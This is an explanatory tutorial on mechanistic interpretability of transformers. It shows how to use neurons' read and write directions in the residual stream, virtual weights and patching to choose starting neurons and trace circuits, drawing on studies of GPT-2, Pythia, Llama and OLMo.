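# Residual-stream directions as starting points for tracing circuits in transformers

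## What neurons and attention heads read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. It computes these scores mainly through attention heads, which move information between positions, and the neurons of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform information at a single position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained model's behaviour through these components and the weights, or learned numbers, that connect them. Their explanation is usually a circuit, a set of components and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject.

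GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use because of its modest size, has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) counted about 630 million candidate connections between the model's components, and about 130 billion in the larger open model Pythia-6.9B. These are too many to inspect one at a time, so someone who wants to explain a behaviour needs to start from a component whose role is already fairly clear and search outward. Neurons are attractive starting points because each one reads from the residual stream along one or two directions and writes to it along a single direction.

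### The residual stream as a sum

At every token position the model maintains a vector, a list of d numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer then adds to it, usually the attention heads first and the MLP neurons after them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer around this running vector, the residual stream. Just before any given layer, its value is exactly

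x = token embedding + positional embedding + the outputs of all earlier components.

Some models, such as Pythia, have no positional term because they add position information only inside the attention computation. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

The stream does no processing of its own, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel. Whatever a component adds at layer 2 remains in the sum at layer 10 unless something in between adds its negative. They saw hints of this in some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would clear information out of the stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can also split the input of any later component exactly into the contributions of earlier ones.

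A direction is a vector in the same d-dimensional space as the stream. The dot product of the two (multiply matching entries and add the results) measures how far the stream points along that direction. This number can encode information such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. Researchers call such a property of the input or of the computation a feature, and they often hypothesise that each feature has its own direction.

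### Neurons

In a model such as GPT-2, a neuron performs two operations:

activation = f(w_in · x + b)

output = activation × w_out

Here w_in is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, and f is a function that lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. We call w_in the neuron's read direction because the activation depends on the stream only through its dot product with w_in, and we call w_out the write direction. Both stay fixed after training, so only the activation changes from one text to the next, and the neuron can only add a multiple of w_out to the stream. An MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add, plus a constant in some models.

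Many newer models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons, which have two read directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula for the common SwiGLU variant as

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x),

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. When the stream points strongly along w_gate, the first factor is large and the sign of the second decides whether the neuron adds w_out or subtracts it. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a neuron whose gate direction stands for "a verb comes next" and whose w_in and w_out both stand for the word "review". If a verb is likely and the stream already leans towards "review", the neuron strengthens that lean. If the stream leans away from "review", the same neuron pushes it further away. Swish also dips slightly below zero for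 weakly negative inputs, and in that range the behaviour reverses. A large activation in a gated neuron therefore means little until one knows its sign.

### Attention heads

An attention head works across positions. It makes three projections of the stream, each much smaller than the stream itself (64 numbers in GPT-2 small):

- the query, q_i = W_Q x_i, which sets what position i matches against;
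- the key, k_j = W_K x_j, which position j offers for matching;
- the value, v_j = W_V x_j, which the head copies from position j if it attends there.

The dot product q_i · k_j, usually divided by a constant, gives a score for each pair of positions. In a language model, position i can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights A_ij that add to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O to return it to d dimensions, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

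Elhage and colleagues simplified this description by multiplying the matrices together. Leaving out the constant, the score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the output at position i is the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix separately determines what it writes when it attends there. If a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the output depends linearly on the stream.

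The induction head, which Elhage and colleagues identified in small two-layer models, shows why the query, key and value projections need separate treatment. If "Mr Dursley" occurs early in a text and "Mr" occurs again later, an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, so the stream at "Dursley" also contains information about "Mr". At that position, the induction head's key projection reads the information about "Mr", which matches the query from the second "Mr", while its value projection reads the information about "Dursley" itself. When the text contains no earlier match, the head attends to the first token (an "attention sink") and writes almost nothing, so a large attention weight is poor evidence of a large effect.

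### Virtual weights

Suppose neuron A in an early layer has activation a. It adds a × w_out(A) to the stream. Neuron B, in a later layer, computes w_in(B) · x + b, and because x is a sum, A's share of that number is

a × (w_in(B) · w_out(A)).

The dot product in brackets behaves like a weight connecting A to B, although the model doesn't store it. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. If the product is 0.4 and A's activation is 3, A raises B's input by 1.2, leaving aside the normalisation step described below. A negative product would lower B's input, and a product of zero would mean that A has no direct effect on B. The same multiplication works for other pairs of components. The dot product of w_out with a token's row of the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit. An earlier write can enter a head through its query, key or value.

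Virtual weights measure only the direct connection. Neuron A might also affect B through a head or neuron between them, and no single product of weights captures that route.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a large overlap is unlikely to arise by chance. Wang measured the overlap between pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small as the cosine of the angle between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction, which is zero for perpendicular directions and one for identical ones. The model has 140,927 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Pairs with a cosine of 0.5 or more also have more strongly correlated activations on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. A large overlap means only that one neuron can influence the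 other, and whether it does in a particular sentence depends on whether the first neuron is active there.

### Why neurons are natural units and stream coordinates are not

A single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 138th, may not mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues explain that if we rotate the whole space of the stream, along with every read and write direction, all the dot products stay the same. The model therefore behaves exactly as before, even though every coordinate now holds a different number. They call this having no privileged basis.

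Neurons are different, because the activation function f acts on each neuron's input separately. Mixing the inputs of two neurons before applying ReLU does not give the same result as mixing their outputs afterwards, so the architecture singles out individual neurons as a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits behind subject-verb agreement, first using the coordinates of the MLP layers' output vectors as units and then using the neuron activations that produce those vectors. The circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller, and the researchers hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

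The rotation argument needs a qualification, because some residual-stream coordinates are statistically unusual in trained models. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Being unusual in this way does not give a coordinate a human-readable meaning.

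A neuron can be a natural unit and still be hard to understand. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had little success forming hypotheses about neurons. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

### Normalisation and superposition

The formulas so far leave out layer normalisation. Before a component reads the stream, the model typically subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned scaling factors (some models skip the subtraction). Elhage and colleagues show that the subtraction and scaling can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division cannot. The division multiplies the whole vector by a positive number that depends on the input, so a virtual weight keeps its sign but varies in strength. This makes it awkward to compare paths through different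 layers.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. The number of neurons writing to the residual stream favors this arrangement. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to it. Some of the overlap between a write direction and a read direction may therefore be interference, and this problem grows in large models.

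### Intervening on a running model

Since weights show only potential connections, researchers also change a model's internal values while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, which is simple but can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of texts. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, on a scale where ablating the whole model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

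Activation patching instead uses a pair of inputs. Arora and colleagues use a benchmark that pairs "The parents", which calls for "are", with "The parent", which calls for "is". A researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes. Path patching narrows the swap to the connection between two chosen components. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a circuit as a choice, for every connection, between keeping its original signal and substituting the one from the altered prompt.

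### One neuron, two questions

A researcher can start tracing a circuit from a neuron once they have identified both its read and write directions with reasonable confidence. To find which earlier components write what the neuron reads, the researcher splits w_in · x into the contributions of the embedding and of each earlier head and neuron. To find which later components read what the neuron writes, they compare w_out with the read directions of later neurons, the matrices of later heads and the unembedding. They then examine the components with strong connections to the neuron, and use interventions to test whether each connection matters on real text.

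A neuron's read and write directions are both needed because we can know when a neuron fires without knowing what its output does. Suppose two neurons have the same read direction, for "review", but one writes along that direction and the other writes against it. The texts that activate them most will look alike, so a label based on those texts would be the same for both, although one neuron strengthens the signal and the other removes it. Gerstner and Schütze call these enrichment and depletion neurons. In all 12 models they examined, the typical neuron leans towards enrichment in the early layers and depletion in the last ones, so neurons with the same firing pattern can have opposite effects at different depths.

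Output weights alone can also be misleading. Earlier work discussed by Gerstner and Schütze classified some neurons as suppressing a particular set of tokens, based on their write directions. Those neurons seem to fire when a token from the set is a plausible but uncertain next word, which can't be inferred from the output weights.

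## Finding a neuron whose input and output can both be identified

A researcher looking for a starting neuron can begin from a behaviour, from output weights or from input weights. Beginning from a behaviour makes sense when the researcher wants to explain a particular prediction and can write two prompts that differ only in what decides it. Activation patching then narrows the search to a layer, and then to single neurons. Output weights suit a survey of the whole model, because comparing every w_out with the unembedding takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. The comparison works best in late layers, where few remaining components could transform what a neuron writes. Input weights are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where the stream still consists mostly of token embeddings.

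Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the first results date from 2023. Similar neurons may be harder to find in current models.

### From a behaviour: the " an" neuron

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, but a language model has to produce the article before that word. In 2023 Miller and Neo studied how GPT-2 chooses between them, in a 48-hour hackathon project that they later extended. They could not easily find a prompt for which GPT-2 small ranked " an" first (the leading space is part of the token), so they switched to GPT-2 Large, whose 36 layers are numbered from 0 to 35. Their prompt opens with a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gives " an" a probability of 64%. Without the pear sentence, other continuations,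 such as "picked up", are more probable.

Replacing "apple" with "lemon" makes " a" the better continuation. Miller and Neo ran both prompts, copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, and measured how the gap between the logits of " an" and " a" changed:

recovery = (patched gap − lemon gap) / (apple gap − lemon gap)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the full apple gap. MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out. The layer 0 result is weak evidence about articles, because that layer is the first MLP to process the one token that differs between the prompts, and researchers often find that GPT-2 small stops working if they ablate it. Layer 31 looked more specific to articles. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, also showed the advantage of " an" jumping after layer 31's MLP.

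Neurons in the same MLP layer do not feed into one another, so Miller and Neo could patch them one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the gap, while patching all of layer 31's MLP recovered 49%. The rest of the layer therefore had almost no net effect, although some of its neurons may have helped while others hurt. Half of the gap remained unexplained. Miller and Neo raised the possibility that a later MLP layer in the lemon run still raises the logit of " a", which a patch at layer 31 would not necessarily prevent.

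A patch on one pair of prompts shows only that the neuron matters for that pair. To see what it does elsewhere, Miller and Neo looked at the 20 texts in a large dataset that activate it most, and found that " an" came next in them. Twenty extreme cases are a poor sample, so they also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text, sorted the neuron's activations into bins 0.2 wide, and counted how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each bin. The share rose somewhat noisily with the activation, and above an activation of about 10 the top prediction was almost always " an". Overall, " an" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times, although it occurred about 12,000 times in the data, which helps explain why a suitable prompt was so hard to find.

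The output weights explain the effect. Miller and Neo define a neuron's congruence with a token as the dot product of w_out with the token's embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so congruence is also the neuron's direct effect on the token's logit per unit of activation, before normalisation. Neuron 892 is more congruent with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model is as congruent with " an". It also has high congruence with "An", " An" and "an".

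The input side is much less clear. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the hackathon entry, wrote that he would have liked to see how the layer's inputs activate the neuron. Miller and Neo later took a brief look, following the dot product of the stream with w_in from layer to layer. The dot product began to build towards activating the neuron only at layer 16, and no single layer stood out after that, so they did not pursue it. They noticed a large increase immediately after layer 31's MLP, which they attributed almost entirely to the neuron's own output. The neuron's read direction is also congruent with " an", though less so than its write direction. Neuron 892 therefore seems, at least partly, to amplify a preference for " an" that earlier layers have begun to form. The step that connects "apple" with " an" probably happens earlier. In the patching experiment, attention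 brought information about "apple" to the position of "picked" at layer 26.

### From output weights: congruence and its limits

A measure based only on weights let Miller and Neo search for similar neurons without writing any prompts. Their first search found the most congruent neuron for each token and favoured neurons that were much more congruent than the second-best. One result was neuron 1921 in layer 28, which matched " though". On the 10 million tokens, however, its activation tracked predictions of " though" poorly, because the neuron also promotes " however". Whenever " however" was the top prediction, the neuron's activation was counted as a failure, even though it was consistent with what the output weights suggest. A description such as "predicts conjunctive adverbs" fits the neuron better than any single token.

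To find neurons with a one-to-one match, Miller and Neo then searched in both directions:

1. For each token, find the neuron most congruent with it.
2. For each neuron, find the token most congruent with it.
3. Keep only the pairs that appear in both lists.
4. Rank the pairs by multiplying two leads: the neuron's lead over the next neuron for that token, and the token's lead over the next token for that neuron.

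The highest-ranked pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i". In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of its token. These are the five best cases out of a very large number, so they show that such neurons exist but not how common they are. The ranking also penalises neurons like the " though" neuron, which have a coherent role that covers several tokens. A neuron with high congruence may still not determine when the model predicts its token, because attention heads or a group of less congruent neurons may determine this instead, or a later layer may cancel what the neuron writes.

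*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) scaled this approach up, scoring each neuron by its highest dot product with any token. In GPT-2 Large, the best neurons for most tokens are in the later layers, so the study took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers and looked for the attention heads that activate them.

Some readers of Miller and Neo's write-up argued for cosine similarity instead of the dot product. In a network with ReLU activations, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but halves every congruence score for that neuron. Cosine similarity stays the same because it ignores length. Miller and Neo replied that length matters, because if two neurons write in the same direction, the one with output weights 100 times larger moves the logit 100 times as far. Both arguments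 are correct, although the first applies only approximately to GPT-2, which uses a smoother function than ReLU. Miller and Neo agreed that a better score might also account for the size of the input weights. Neither measure includes the neurons' activations, so comparing the strength of two neurons also requires running the model on real text. Cosine similarity is enough to identify which tokens a neuron's output resembles.

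### Prediction and suppression neurons

A single best-matching token is a crude summary of a neuron that affects a whole category of tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) instead compared each neuron's w_out with every token in the vocabulary and measured the kurtosis and skew of the resulting distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of the distribution sits in extreme tails, and skew measures whether the longer tail is on the positive or negative side. Neither depends on the length of w_out, so the dispute about length does not affect them.

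If a neuron strongly affects a few hundred related tokens and barely affects the other 50,000, the distribution of its effects across the vocabulary has high kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues call it a prediction neuron if the skew is positive, meaning that it raises the logits of the affected tokens. One of their examples raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A neuron with negative skew is a suppression neuron, such as one that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. They also found partition neurons, which shift most of the vocabulary up or down and are identified by high variance rather than high kurtosis. One of these raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that do not.

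In all five GPT-2 medium models that Gurnee and colleagues examined, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onwards, and suppression neurons abruptly take over near the end. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that GPT-2's shared embedding matrix alone produces it. Many neurons of both types act on the same category of tokens. The researchers suggest that the model combines several slightly unreliable estimates of, say, whether a year comes next. If so, the first year-related neuron a search finds is only one of several that contribute to the estimate.

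Some important neurons have almost no direct effect on any logit. Neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium model had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its effects on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at high values, the residual stream vector became much longer, so the final normalisation divided it by a larger number. This moved all the logits closer together, which made the model less certain but largely preserved its ranking of tokens. A search by congruence or kurtosis would miss this neuron, as well as neurons that act mainly on attention heads, including some that Gurnee and colleagues found can effectively switch a head off.

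### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron's output weights do not show when it fires. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across separately trained models, hypothesizing that these are more likely to have a single clear meaning. They used five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They correlated the activations of each neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four across 100 million tokens.

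With so many neurons to choose from, some pairs will correlate well by accident. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and gave each neuron an excess correlation:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the first model, about 1.3%, scored above 0.5, the cutoff that Gurnee and colleagues used to call a neuron universal. They acknowledge that this cutoff is arbitrary. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, at 1.26%, and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. Since the models compared in each case differed only in their random starting weights, the overlap between models with different designs or training data is probably smaller.

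Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that detect something specific. To label them, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activation was explained by one property of the text. Some neurons respond to a particular word. Others respond to a single letter and to tokens beginning with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a universal neuron. There are also neurons for a comma in the previous token, for absolute position in the text, for grammatical features such as negation, and for topics such as medicine or places in Canada. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons are also prediction, suppression or partition neurons. These are good candidates for a starting neuron because we can interpret both when they fire and how they affect the output.

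Many universal neurons have near duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. Few of these near duplicates have the same weights, so they may behave alike on common inputs and differ on rare ones. Duplication complicates causal tests because removing one neuron may have little effect on the model while a similar one remains.

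Universality is also a weak guide to how much a neuron matters. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more when the neurons were in the first layer than when they were in deeper layers. The number of universal neurons grew during training, particularly in the deeper layers, but those in layers 3 to 5 were the most likely to stop being universal. A neuron found in one training checkpoint may therefore have a different role in a later one.

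Gurnee and colleagues took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found compact neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which seems to conflict with that conclusion. The two results are compatible if a neuron can contribute to a behaviour in one model without having a counterpart in another.

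### Comparing a neuron's read and write directions

Comparing a neuron's read directions with its write direction gives a first idea of what the neuron does to the information it detects. Gerstner and Schütze define six input-output classes for gated neurons, using the cosine between w_in and w_out and the cosine between w_gate and w_out. They treat a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value as clearly different from zero.

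| Class | w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | similar or opposed | adds more of the direction it detects |
| Depletion | opposed | similar or opposed | removes the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | strengthens the stream's lean along w_in, in either direction |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | unrelated | pushes against the stream's lean along w_in |
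| Proportional change | unrelated | similar or opposed | adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on w_in |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes a direction that it does not read |

The sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out does not affect a neuron's class, because reversing both w_in and w_out flips that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour. The neuron for "review" and expected verbs in the previous section is an example of conditional enrichment.

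In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. But the cosines between their read and write directions are rarely close to 1, so these neurons usually write something related to what they detect rather than an exact copy. For instance, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

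Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B, an open model. The enrichment neuron was the easiest to follow. It detects when the model is already leaning towards predicting "review" and strengthens that prediction, for example at the line break after an e-book's description, where a review often begins. The conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the model is predicting words like "today" or "nowadays" but not yet "these", which makes sense because "these days" could come next.

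The depletion neuron was the hardest. Judging by its weights, it appears to remove "again", and it often does so when the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". But when "again" is plausible, as it is after "once", the input to the gate is slightly negative, the sign of the activation flips, and the neuron reinforces "again", the opposite of what one would predict from its class label. Gerstner and Schütze chose all six examples from late layers and for their interpretability, and they warn that other neurons may be less clear.

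In several of these neurons, w_gate and w_in are almost perpendicular and yet detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads along (1, 0) twice activates positively for half of all possible inputs. One that reads along (1, 0) and (0, 1) does so only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of inputs, so it detects (1, 1) more precisely. A researcher identifying the input of a gated neuron therefore has to interpret the two read directions together, because either one alone gives too broad a picture.

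Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, had earlier found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, which do not use gates. In most layers, the closest matches between write and read directions were within the same layer, often between a neuron's own two directions. Kearney had expected the write directions in one layer to match the read directions of the next few layers. Kearney called the neurons that repeat their input "preserve" neurons and those that oppose it "erase" neurons. The whole MLP layer's output along a preserve neuron's read direction correlated strongly with the layer's input along that direction. Removing the neuron eliminated or reversed this correlation.

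A neuron's class is less informative about its effect in gated models. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) measured how far each MLP layer cancels what the layer before it wrote. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, the cancellation comes from active neurons whose read and write directions oppose each other. In gated models, most or all of it comes from neurons that would strengthen the signal if their gates were open. Their gates are closed, and the small negative value of a closed gate reverses their effect. These neurons account for 71% to 140% of the total cancellation, depending on the model. The figure can exceed 100% because other groups of neurons offset part of the cancellation.

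### From input weights: context-sensitive neurons in the first layer

To find neurons by their inputs, one can choose a property and test which read direction tracks it best. Kearney did this in GPT-2 Medium with 5,000 tokens that had a given property and 5,000 that did not. At layer 5, the best read direction classified tokens as repeated or not with 94% accuracy. The best write direction reached 87% and the best single coordinate of the stream 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison with coordinates is a little unfair, since each layer has 4,096 read directions to choose from and the stream has only 1,024 coordinates. The method also requires the researcher to think of the property in advance, and a good score does not show that the model uses the information.

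In the first layer a researcher can derive a neuron's input almost entirely from the weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked this out for GPT-2 small. Before the first attention layer, the stream at each position holds only a token embedding and a positional embedding. All that a first-layer neuron knows about the surrounding text must therefore come through the 12 heads of that layer. Gibson showed that the attention a head pays to an earlier token is approximately

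attention = (preference for that position × preference for that token) / denominator,

where the denominator is the sum of the same product over all the positions that the head can attend to. For a given current token and position, the weights fix both preferences. Only the denominator depends on the rest of the text.

Six of the heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens are present. Their denominators average over many tokens, so they come out at roughly the same value in most texts. Gibson measured them once, on a single "calibration text", and treated them as constants from then on. Each token in the vocabulary then makes a fixed contribution to each neuron. To compute it, Gibson passed the token's embedding through each head's OV matrix, took the dot product with the neuron's w_in, scaled the result by the constants and added up the six heads. The neuron's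 input from the context is approximately

sum over positions of (position weight × contribution of the token at that position).

This is a weighted word count. Listing the tokens with the largest positive and negative contributions shows what kind of text the neuron responds to. Gibson fixed the current token at " the" and the position at the middle of the context window, and kept the neurons that received a large contribution from at least 20 tokens.

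Tokens such as "UK", "favour", "centre" and "behaviour" push neuron 704 up, while "color", "center", "realize" and "Texas" push it down. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It did not activate on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it from activations there. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code. Labels based on top-activating texts can reflect quirks of the dataset rather than properties of the model. The token lists are less vulnerable to this known problem because they come from the weights.

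On 1,000 texts from the web, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads, and left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It is less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of very common words such as "the" and "of", because these change the denominators. On the Bible, for example, it consistently underestimated the input to a neuron for religious text. The test covers only the six heads' contribution, and the current token and the other heads can still determine whether the neuron fires.

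Extending the method to newer models will be difficult because many of them use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. A head in such a model could attend more to one token than another at some positions and less at others, so a single list of contributions per token might not exist.

### Accepting a starting neuron

Each of these searches produces candidates with one well-understood side. Before tracing a circuit from a candidate, a researcher should check three things:

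- The neuron's activations across their whole range. Averages within bins, as in the test of the " an" neuron, are more reliable than a list of the top 20 texts, and for gated neurons the bins should include negative activations. It is also worth counting how often the neuron is inactive when the behaviour occurs, since this shows how much of the behaviour must come from elsewhere.
- The weights at both ends. The read directions should match something that the embedding or earlier components write, and w_out something that the unembedding or later components read. Gurnee and colleagues fold in the scaling and mean subtraction of the normalisation step before making such comparisons, so that unrelated directions have an average cosine of zero. Lists of matching tokens need some care, because Miller and Neo found that certain odd tokens rank highly for many neurons.
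- A causal effect. Patching or ablating the neuron should change the output in the direction that its activation and w_out predict, and on more than one pair of prompts. A weak effect does not rule the neuron out if it has near duplicates.

Neuron 892 is a good candidate judging by its activations and output weights, and it has a large causal effect on the one pair of prompts that Miller and Neo patched. But its input is only partly identified, because the signal that activates it builds up gradually over about 15 layers. Only four layers come after it, which leaves little room to trace its output. Gibson's analysis explains what activates neuron 704, and nearly all of the model's layers come after it, but tracing its output would still require finding which later heads and neurons read it.

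## Finding the attention heads that respond to a neuron's output

An attention head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value projections, so a neuron can affect a later head in three ways. The neuron's output can change where the head attends from the neuron's position, how much attention that position receives from later ones, and what the head copies from it. We can calculate all three effects from the model's weights and a few vectors recorded during a run, which makes it practical to check a neuron's effect on every later head.

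### The three direct effects

Suppose a neuron with activation a adds a × w_out to the stream at one position. In a later layer, a head gives a score to each pair of positions: the destination d, which does the attending, and a source s, which it can attend to. (Here d stands for a position, not for the size of the stream.) Leaving normalisation aside for now, the score is

S_ds = q_d · k_s / √d_h,

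where d_h is the number of entries in each query and key.

If the neuron fires at the destination, the query gains a W_Q w_out, and the score for every source s changes by

a (W_Q w_out) · k_s / √d_h.

If the neuron fires at a source, the key there gains a W_K w_out. The score that a later destination d gives to the neuron's position then changes by

a q_d · (W_K w_out) / √d_h.

The value at the neuron's position also changes, so at the destination the head adds

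A_ds a W_O W_V w_out,

where A_ds is the attention weight from d to s. When a position attends to itself, its query and key both change. The score then gains both of the terms above and a further term, a² (W_Q w_out) · (W_K w_out) / √d_h.

The value-side effect is proportional to the activation as long as the attention weights stay the same. The other two effects pass through softmax, which turns scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials:

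A_ds = exp(S_ds) / (sum over all sources t of exp(S_dt)).

Adding the same number c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(c), and the two factors cancel. A neuron that raises the scores of all sources equally therefore does nothing to the attention weights, however strongly it fires. On the query side, only differences between keys matter. The neuron multiplies the ratio of the attention on source s to the attention on source t by

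exp(a (W_Q w_out) · (k_s − k_t) / √d_h).

A neuron can change a head's attention pattern through the keys only if its activation differs between positions. If it fires equally strongly everywhere, it shifts every key by the same vector, which changes all the scores for a given destination by the same amount.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a head with d_h = 1 can attend to three tokens: BOS, which marks the beginning of a text, and two ordinary words. W_Q multiplies the coordinate that the neuron writes to by 2, and nothing else contributes to the query. BOS has key 1 and value 0, and each word has key 0 and value 1.

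When the neuron is inactive, the query and all three scores are 0, so each token receives a third of the attention and the head's output is 0.667. When the activation rises to 1, the query becomes 2 and the scores become 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so BOS receives 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787 of the attention and the output falls to 0.213. Activating the neuron therefore cuts the head's output by about two thirds, even though the head copies nothing the neuron writes.

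If the key were 1 at all three tokens, the same neuron would have no effect. If W_Q had a weight of −2, attention to BOS would fall to 0.063 and the output would rise to 0.937.

The size of the effect also depends on where the head already attends. Raising the activation from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.213 to 0.035, a much smaller change than raising it from 0 to 1. A neuron with a large query-side effect on the scores can therefore look unimportant in a text where the head already gives BOS most of its attention.

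### Neurons that turn a head off

Real heads often attend mainly to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a finding by Barbero and colleagues that almost 80% of the attention in Llama-3 405B falls on this token. The usual explanation is that attention weights have to add to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy puts most of its weight on BOS. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that single neurons control how much some heads attend to BOS, and therefore how much effect those heads have.

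They tested this in GPT-2 medium. The first position can attend only to itself, so the stream at BOS is the same in every text, and each head has one fixed key for it, k_BOS. This makes it possible to score a neuron and a head without choosing any prompts:

score = w_out · (W_Qᵀ k_BOS).

This score is the query-side formula for BOS with w_out scaled to length 1 and without the activation and the constant √d_h. If the score is positive, the neuron should increase attention to BOS when it fires.

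Some large scores will arise by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons with random directions. In a stream with 1,024 dimensions, random directions give scores centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/32 of the largest possible score. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, and the highest of 4,096 random scores would typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above zero. The best neuron's score in a layer is evidence of a connection only if it is well above that.

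For head 0 in layer 5, the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 was neuron 3594. Gurnee and colleagues then tested the connection with path ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution only from this head's input. They did this at randomly chosen tokens in the second half of the context, because a token near the start has few other positions to attend to. Where the neuron had been active, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output.

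The output grows because heads write very little when they attend to BOS. In the median head of this model, the vector written from BOS is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. We can separate the head's output into two parts:

output = (1 − A_BOS) × (average over the other sources) + A_BOS × (what the head writes from BOS).

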